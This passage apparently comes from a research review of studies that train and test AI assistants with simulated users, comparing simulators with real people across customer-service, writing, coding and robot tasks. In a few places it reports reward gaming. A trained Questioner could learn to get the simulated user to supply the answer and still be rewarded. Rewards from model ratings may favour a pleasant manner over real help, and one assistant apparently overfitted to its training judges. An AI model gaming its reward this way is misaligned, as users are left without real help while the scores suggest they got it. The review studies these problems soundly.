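|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than users of the prompted model. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes, so the 10.4% saving is about three minutes.

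The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This matches the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so the figure appears to be in percentage points and to refer to satisfaction with the document rather than the conversation. The percentages fit groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the untrained model. With groups that small, the margin of error on each difference in the lower two rows is about 18 points. The improvement in engagement (21 points) is probably real, the one in very good documents is borderline, and the one in good documents could easily be due to chance.

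The prompted model is a useful comparison because it also asked questions. Its ratings rose during the conversation, as CollabLLM's did, but were lower on average, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Ratings of the untrained model fell in longer conversations. Training on simulated users therefore seems to have worked better than prompting for questions, although one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given.

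Participants rated their own documents, a more relevant measure than the similarity scores in the picture study. But they couldn't leave before the eighth exchange, so the study doesn't show whether they would have put up with CollabLLM's questions if they had been free to stop.

Training on simulated users may not improve results with real users. CollabLLM uses a role-playing simulator, a general assistant model instructed to act as a user. A study with 283 people found no gain from training on a simulator of that type.

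### A robot with one human user

Simulated users differ from people in how much they say, and a small experiment with a household robot shows how a trained model handles shorter answers. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to direct a robot that finds and moves objects. A user might ask for "a timekeeping device" from a desk with several clocks. The robot can look around, but only the user knows which clock they want.

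Gemini 3 Flash played the user in training, with access to the identity of the intended object and what the robot had found. The researchers first fine-tuned the questioning model on examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for progress on the task. In tasks with similar-looking objects or furniture, they also rewarded the model for asking questions, with a cap of three or fewer. On 65 tasks with vague instructions, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 36.9% to 56.9%.

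They then ran 50 of these tasks twice, once with Gemini as the user and once with a person. The robot succeeded 29 times with Gemini and 27 times with the person, although the person's answers averaged only 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2. The extra failures came mostly from short answers that didn't single out the right object.

This is encouraging, because the model had learned from answers seven times as long. But there was only one human user, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points. A robot task also has a short correct answer, such as "the white one", while a four-word answer to a question about a personal statement leaves out much more.

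The simulated user was fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 of its answers by hand, 47 were accurate and sufficient, two were too vague and one was wrong.

In separate trials on a physical robot, the model asked an average of 0.55 questions per task when the instructions were deliberately vague, fewer than in the two other groups of tasks (0.70 and 0.90). It completed 55% of the vague tasks and failed some of the others because it didn't ask. The reward may have contributed to this pattern, since it encouraged questions wherever there were similar objects or furniture, even if the instruction already made clear which one the user meant.

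## How simulated users differ from real ones

In the picture study, training helped far more with the simulated user than with people. We can't tell from that study where the simulator went wrong, because people described a photograph in front of them while the simulator answered from a written description. A better comparison uses the same task and assistant for both.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

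Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, which has 165 tasks set in an online shop and an airline. The customer gets a written instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can search and change a database but must follow company policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

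Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited people to play the same part, with the same instructions and the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much groups of people differ.

They compared four kinds of behaviour, mostly with word lists and text patterns:

- **Communication style** covers things like message length, politeness and punctuation.
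- **Information pattern** is how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions, pushback and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- **Error reaction** covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan.

For each measure, the simulator gets a score for how closely its figure *M* matches the human figure *H*:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The score is 100 when the two are equal and falls when either is larger. For GPT-4o as the customer, some of the figures work out like this:

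| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Change the plan or request | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Averaging these scores gives one number for each kind of behaviour, *D₁* to *D₄*. The researchers then add two comparisons. The calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. *Eval* measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match those people gave in a survey after each conversation. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

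$$\mathrm{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\right)$$

Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, so a simulator can't be expected to score much higher. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0. The table shows it and ten others.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
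| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 69.5 |
| CoSER-8B (fine-tuned) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
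| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| HumanLike-7B (fine-tuned) | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 |

The index weights all six parts equally, which is fairly arbitrary. About 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style, which is measured partly by how often a message contains a long dash. A Questioner probably learns little from its users' punctuation. How much users reveal matters far more, and the best simulators come reasonably close to people on that measure. The differences on each part are therefore more useful than the total.

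### What the simulators make too easy

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked them to identify the order, they replied "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

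Simulators also tend to give information earlier than real users. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Deng and colleagues found that a Questioner trained on such users can do well with generic questions. It also gets little practice with two-word replies.

Real users also complain more than simulated ones. In an airline task where the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to the one it had found. If a simulated user never gets annoyed, the Questioner faces no penalty for a pointless question unless the researchers add one.

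The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by being cooperative and forthcoming.

That is probably part of the explanation, but people also make mistakes when they follow someone else's instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on 18 of the retail tasks and examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The user was to blame for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. In one task, the user has to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches. If the user overlooks that condition, the agent can do everything they ask and still fail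 the check. Real customers would be less likely to make this mistake because they would know which keyboard they wanted.

The survey answers in the larger study fit this reading. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. So the 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator doesn't directly measure how many customers had unsolved problems.

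Simulated users' ratings also differ from people's, which matters because some training methods reward an assistant based on a model's ratings, as CollabLLM does for engagement. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall rating was higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings may reward a pleasant manner too much.

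### Why a stronger model isn't a better customer

In this study, these problems mostly persisted as models improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues plotted the index against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two assistants answered better. The two rose together only in OpenAI's GPT series, and that trend depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score of 62.1, since the five later GPT models all scored between 71.2 and 73.5.

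The likely reason, which the study didn't test, is that chat models learn to be good assistants. They learn to write complete, courteous messages and help the conversation along, which a typical customer doesn't do. More of that training won't necessarily make a model better at playing the customer, and might make it worse.

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a persona prompt, they asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and get frustrated after errors.

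| | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite phrase | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Error-reaction score | | 73.6 | 50.1 |
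| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But the usual prompt already produced about the right amount of uncertainty, and the new one doubled it. The new prompt was also meant to produce frustration, but emotional messages became rarer. The lower error-reaction score and worse calibration account for about nine-tenths of the fall in the index.

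Some of this could be noise, because an emotion rate of around 1% in 50 conversations is only a handful of messages. But it fits a pattern that *RealUserSim* (2026) calls directive amplification, where models take hand-written instructions about behaviour to unnatural extremes, to a degree that varies by model. The instruction "express uncertainty", for example, doesn't specify that people do so in about one message in sixteen.

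In this study, fine-tuning didn't help either. The four models that researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B included 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role.

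Small size can't be the whole reason, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, while HumanLike-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, scored 59.8. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at following instructions. None of the four learned simulators was trained on conversations from this study, so a model trained on real customer-service conversations might do better. The index also doesn't measure what an assistant would learn from practising on them, which would take a separate experiment.

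### People who were also playing a part

The main weakness of the 451-person study is that its "real users" were acting and had not, for example, actually bought an air purifier. Someone with their own money at stake might be more patient, or angrier, and would know details that the instruction leaves out. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the conversations and discarded those in which people seemed to play their part badly or fill in the survey carelessly. This screening is sensible, but it removes some of the confused and half-hearted behaviour that a deployed assistant would encounter.

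The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. They talked to only one agent. When the researchers repeated part of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five simulators ranked in roughly the same order, but the researchers didn't collect new human conversations for comparison.

The word lists are also crude. The program counts "instead" as a change of plan whether or not the agent has made a mistake, so the error-reaction score doesn't strictly measure reactions to errors. For style, a separate classifier gave some support to the main finding, labelling 70% of the default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

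The scores also compare averages. If people are polite in 15% of messages because some always are and most never are, a simulator that is polite in 15% of its messages in every conversation would match them perfectly on this measure. A Questioner trained on it would get no practice with users who are always polite or with users who never are.

### Some groups fit the simulator worse than others

Seshadri and colleagues looked for such differences between people. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups: speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English in three age bands each, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and GPT-4o also played the simulated customer.

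The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

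The simulator's success rates were also further from the second group's, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. Among the younger groups, the error was highest for African American Vernacular English speakers and for Indians, at 18.9 points each. The study doesn't establish why. It can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups, because all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black.

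The way the researchers sorted the tasks somewhat inflates these error figures. They ran each task five times with the simulator and grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded. With people in the US, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but it would probably have succeeded on some of those in a sixth simulated attempt too. Chance of this kind is less likely to explain the gap on tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people, but there were only three such tasks.

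As in the larger study, the simulator used polite phrases more often than people did (in 39.2% of messages, compared with 19.9%). It also asked questions more often (18.8% compared with 9.8%). But its messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words compared with roughly 11 to 15 in the various groups. Both studies can be right if people mix very short messages with long ones.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the simulator's prompt. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for African American Vernacular English speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but increased it for Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. With only 18 tasks, some of these shifts may be due to chance, but they give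 little reason to expect one prompt to work for every group.

### Planning a trip or a meal

Customer service differs from the requests in STaR-GATE, where people want advice that suits them. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied more similar tasks in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*. They asked 146 people to plan trips, meals, presents or ways to learn a skill with an assistant, and compared the 2,124 resulting conversations with 1,856 simulated ones. GPT-4 wrote the simulated users' profiles, much as it wrote STaR-GATE's personas. The human participants described themselves and could swap a task that didn't fit their lives, so they had less acting to do.

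Real users more often settled one thing before raising the next, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing presents. The two groups also differed in how broad their questions were, how they gave feedback and how readily they noticed invented facts. They were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth or several in turn, and in how useful the conversations were.

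The conditions differed slightly, as people talked to models from several companies and had 79 different tasks, while simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22. Still, the difference in planning matters for a Questioner. A person who works step by step may not have thought about dessert when the assistant asks about it in its first message, whereas a simulated user can answer straight away from its profile.

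### The case for simulators

A simulator that doesn't sound human can still help researchers choose between assistants if it produces the same ranking as real users do. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimulatorArena*, using 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, then rated the assistants. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations, and a model rated the assistants' performance.

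With an ordinary prompt, the simulator wrote about 90 words per message in maths tutoring, compared with 16 for people. When the researchers gave it a profile of a particular user, describing traits such as message length and how the user asked for clarification and gave feedback, its messages shrank to about 24 words. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings, which is 1 when both give the same ranking, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

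Profiles drawn from real conversations worked where Zhou and colleagues' hand-written persona prompt failed, but more detail wasn't always better. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the user interacts. As the researchers added other information, the simulator followed the interaction traits less closely. It also still struggled to make grammar mistakes or leave sentences unfinished.

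Some of the agreement between the simulator's results and the real conversations could arise because GPT-4o extracted each user's profile from the same conversation that the results were later compared with. If a poor assistant had made someone impatient, for example, the profile might describe an impatient user, and the simulated user would then be difficult for the same assistant.

The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations, each covering one assistant at one difficulty level or on one type of document. Dou and colleagues used averages because single conversations are noisy. People who used the same assistant on the same document topic gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. STaR-GATE, by contrast, uses the simulator to pick the best of ten conversations with one user. A simulator that ranks nine assistants well can still be a poor guide to which question worked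 better.

### Replaying real coding sessions

Recordings of people doing their own work avoid the problem of acting, but they don't show how the person would have replied to a different assistant. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to fill that gap for coding agents. From each recorded session, their system models what the user wanted, what counted as satisfying each wish and what led the user to raise it. For example, a user might object to a code change only if the agent saves it too early. During a replay with a new agent, the simulator checks these conditions after every turn and then replies in the user's style.

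A judge model compared the simulator's replies with what the user had written in 89 sessions and scored their similarity at 53.2 out of 100. The next-best simulator, which had the user's later messages in its prompt, scored 51.3. When the simulators wrote three replies in a row, their scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4 respectively. A simulator's replies drift from the real person's as a conversation goes on, even when it has a recording of the conversation to work from.

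Kim and colleagues also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored the agents by how much of the work each finished and how many messages the user needed. With a good simulator, the second agent should score higher. It won 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf. With the three rival simulators it won between 51% and 56%, which could be chance. But in about half the replays, the SWE-WhatIf user also asked for work the real user had never requested.

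The most direct evidence comes from 16 developers who read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Five developers found the simulated version wordier or more formal than they are.

The simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, and reacts only to things the recording gives evidence about. This also limits the method for training a Questioner, because if a new agent asks a good question that nobody raised in the original session, the recording may not contain the answer.

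## How the choice of simulator changes the trained assistant

A simulator can differ from people in ways that hardly affect what an assistant learns from it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the choice of simulator affects the assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had people compare the results.

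### One assistant and four practice partners

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B, a small open chat model. All four simulators use a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-14B, in different ways:

- Role-play 1 is the common approach. A prompt tells the model to act as a human user with a given goal and not to be too detailed.
- Role-play 2 opens with a real user's first message, and the model plays the user from then on.
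- Role-play 3 adds a randomly chosen description of behaviour to the prompt, such as being impatient and expecting quick answers.
- The learned simulator is the same model after fine-tuning on what real users typed in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024.

Each practice conversation has a goal, such as making a text more concise, which another model extracted from a real conversation. The simulator sees the goal, but the assistant has to work it out. The conversation lasts up to five exchanges. Two judge models then read it along with the goal, and each scores the assistant from 0 to 10. The average is the reward for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that CIGAsk also uses.

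The judges, their scoring instructions, the starting assistant and the training method were the same throughout, so any difference is due to the simulator, chance or both. Chance matters because the researchers trained one assistant per simulator, and two runs with the same simulator can turn out differently.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants first picked a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read the post. They then wrote with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

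| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play 1, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against role-play 1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with role-play 1 brought no detectable benefit, while training with the learned simulator brought a modest one. The three results are also consistent, since the Bradley–Terry model uses the first two to predict a 57.5% win rate for the third, almost exactly what the researchers found.

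Participants often described replies from the assistant trained with the learned simulator as natural and personal, but it tended to lose when they wanted a short or strictly formatted reply.

People tested only the simplest of the three role-playing simulators, so the study doesn't show that all such simulators are useless. CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, and users were more engaged with its assistant than with the untrained model. But its simulator had a finished document as its goal, its assistant was larger, and its reward included success at the task. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

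The study also provides little evidence about clarifying questions. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants to collaborate well in general, and the winning assistant may not have asked more or better questions than the others. The side-by-side format could even put a good question at a disadvantage. If one assistant offers a draft and the other asks who the readers are, a participant may reasonably choose the draft, for the same reason that raters of single replies do. All the tasks involved writing, where people can judge a draft by reading it, but a person with a medical or legal problem may not be able to tell which reply served them better.

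### More realistic prompts and larger simulators

The researchers compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. Each assistant reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Three judge models, none of them used in training, then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's.

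| Simulator used in training | Underlying model | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 51.1% |
| Role-play 1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play 2 | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play 3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play 3 | Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Role-play 3 | Qwen3-32B | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
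| Learned | Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Simple changes to role-play helped. Replacing only the first message with a real one raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, compared with a gap of 7.9 points between role-play 1 and the learned simulator of the same size. This is a sensible first step for anyone who has a collection of real requests but can't fine-tune a simulator.

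Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger model makes a better learned simulator but not a better role-playing one. They suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluent messages but not more human ones, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely. Their results support a weaker contrast, because size may have helped role-playing a little too. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter learned simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. For role-play with the Qwen3 models, the same comparison gave 53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. However, the assistant trained with the 14-billion learned simulator beat the one trained with the 32-billion role-player 57.4% of the time, so size alone didn't make up the difference between the two kinds of simulator.

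WildBench may favour the learned simulator because its conversations and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The researchers kept the two sets of conversations separate, but the users and their habits are similar. The human study avoids this problem, which may be one reason its effect is smaller (58.1%, against 68.4% on WildBench).

The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with role-play 1, the learned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in maths or coding. STaR-GATE's requests for advice are closer to creative writing, where a good response depends on what the user wants, than to maths, where the correct answer is the same whoever asks.

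### Scoring well only with a training partner

Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with each simulator in new conversations. They added a second learned simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations with different assistants and used only for testing. The scores are the training judges' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play 1 | Trained with role-play 2 | Trained with role-play 3 | Trained with learned simulator |
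|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator did best with every user, including the three role-players it had not trained with. The assistant trained with role-play 1 was only 0.2 points behind when role-play 1 was the user, but 5.0 points behind with role-play 3 and 9.8 points behind with the second learned simulator. A researcher who tested only with role-play 1 would conclude that the two assistants were equally good.

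Assistants should be compared only within a row, where the simulator is the same, because some simulators are harder for every assistant. Andukuri and colleagues tested STaR-GATE's Questioner with other Roleplayers, but this did not show whether it had adapted to the one it trained with. A similar comparison with a second Questioner, trained with a different Roleplayer, would show this.

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to predictable simulated users. A role-playing model replies in much the same way each time, so practice conversations follow a few patterns, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. An unexpected reply puts the assistant in a situation it hasn't practised, where it is more likely to make a mistake that takes the conversation even further from what it practised. Consistent with this, the assistant trained with role-play 2 fell further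 behind as conversations grew longer when the learned simulator played the user, but the gap hardly changed when role-play 2 did. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier result from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where a program that practised with a model of human players coordinated well with real ones.

However, testing with a new simulator doesn't reveal every kind of overfitting. With the learned simulator as the user, the assistant trained with role-play 1 still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between them. It may have overfitted to the two judges used in training, since they also scored this test. On WildBench, where the judges were new, its advantage was much smaller.

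The ranking can also depend on when training stops. In an exploratory experiment, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Not Every User Says It All*, 2026) trained customer-service agents with a smaller and a larger simulator. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

### UserLM: fine-tuning on the user's side of the conversation

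The learned simulator follows the method Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained a model, UserLM, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o first summarised in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM learned to write an opening message from that summary, then each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a marker that ends the conversation.

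Without a summary, researchers can't direct the simulator to a particular task, but if the summary contains everything the user said, the simulator just repeats it.

One way to test such a model is its perplexity on messages from new people:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the average log-probability per token, with its sign reversed and the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. On conversations from a different dataset, UserLM-8B's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the chat version of the same Llama model. Naous and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, than from fine-tuning a chat model.

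UserLM also behaved more like a user in specific ways:

| Measure | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a message is human-written, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 39% | 94% | not tested |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | not tested |

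In the test of the user's role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user to tell it. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer about 61% of the time. A Questioner that practised with such a user could learn to ask the user for the answer and still be rewarded, which wouldn't help a person who needed the answer.

With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's score as an assistant on maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no people did the same tasks, so we can't check. UserLM often added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a particular function name, while GPT-4o almost never did when it simulated the user. Some of the assistant's failures may therefore be due to the simulator's mistakes. The researchers also had to add simple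 rules to filter out bad messages from UserLM in these conversations.

Naous and colleagues didn't train an assistant with UserLM, so there was no such assistant for people to test. The human study by Suh and colleagues is the closest substitute, because their simulator was trained on data from the same source in much the same way.

### Why a low realism score can go with useful training

These results seem to conflict with the 451-person study, in which UserLM scored lower than GPT-4o for realism (62.0 versus 71.2). If fine-tuned simulators are less like people, it is odd that an assistant learns more from one.

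The two studies set very different tasks. Zhou and colleagues gave their simulators written instructions for a customer-service problem, including names, order numbers and conditions to follow, but UserLM had learned to write messages from a one-line summary of a goal. Suh and colleagues used open conversations like those their simulator had learned from. The customer-service task tests whether a simulator can carry out a script, while open conversation mainly tests how well it imitates the way people talk.

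The parts of the realism index support the same conclusion. UserLM scores a total of 55 points lower than GPT-4o across the six parts. About 34 of those points come from the information score, which includes how many order numbers and similar details a customer gives per message. Another 18 come from clarification. UserLM sounded certain in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and uncertain in 3.0%, compared with 7.3%. The two models score almost the same on communication style, and UserLM is closer to people in how it reacts to errors. If a simulator gives out order numbers unrealistically, that may do little harm to an assistant that is learning to help with blog posts.

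The index also compares only averages, and an assistant may benefit from a simulator whose averages differ from those of real users but whose replies vary as much as theirs. One part of the index scores how well the simulator rates the agent, but that ability did not affect Suh and colleagues' training because separate judges supplied the reward.

Zhou and colleagues say that the agent succeeded less often with the fine-tuned models than with people because the models have trouble following complicated instructions. This trouble may also have lowered the models' realism scores. That is plausible for UserLM, an 8-billion-parameter model built from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. Suh and colleagues built their simulator from a larger chat model, so it may have kept more of this ability, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

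The results are therefore compatible, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to score all of Suh and colleagues' simulators for realism in open conversation and check whether their ranking matches that of the assistants trained with them. Another would be to train customer-service agents with UserLM and with GPT-4o, then have people use both. Without such tests, a realism score from one kind of task is weak evidence about which simulator to use for training on another kind.

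### Turing-RL: rewarding messages that pass for human

UserLM learns by raising the probability of what a particular user wrote, but the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for any message that could pass for the user's. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge model reads the user's earlier messages and two candidate replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated reply is). The reward is

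$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, meaning the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because in early experiments the simulator learned to seem more human than the real users.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's message from each pair. If people can't tell the difference, they should choose the generated message half the time.

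| How the simulator learned | Generated message chosen, chat | Generated message chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL did clearly better than fine-tuning alone but no better than the reward for similarity. On chat, it did significantly better than both, and people chose its messages over real ones 57% of the time. For a simulator, that is not obviously better than 50%, because a preference above chance may mean that some exaggeration of human traits survived the cap. Fine-tuning alone had already reached 49% on chat, so judgements of single messages may not be sensitive enough to show which simulator is better to practise on.

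None of the people who judged the simulator's messages used an assistant trained with it. A simulator can also write convincing individual messages but still reveal information in the wrong order over a whole conversation.

### MIMESIS: simulating what users think and how they make things difficult

Chat logs record what users typed but not why, so *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also uses conversations in which people explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Its simulator, which has 4 or 9 billion parameters, first learns from ordinary conversations, then learns to write a private thought before each message. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, it practises 13 difficult behaviours found in real conversations, including keeping criteria to itself, changing requirements a little at a time, and failing to cooperate when asked for clarification.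 A Questioner trained with a helpful simulator gets too little practice with this last behaviour.

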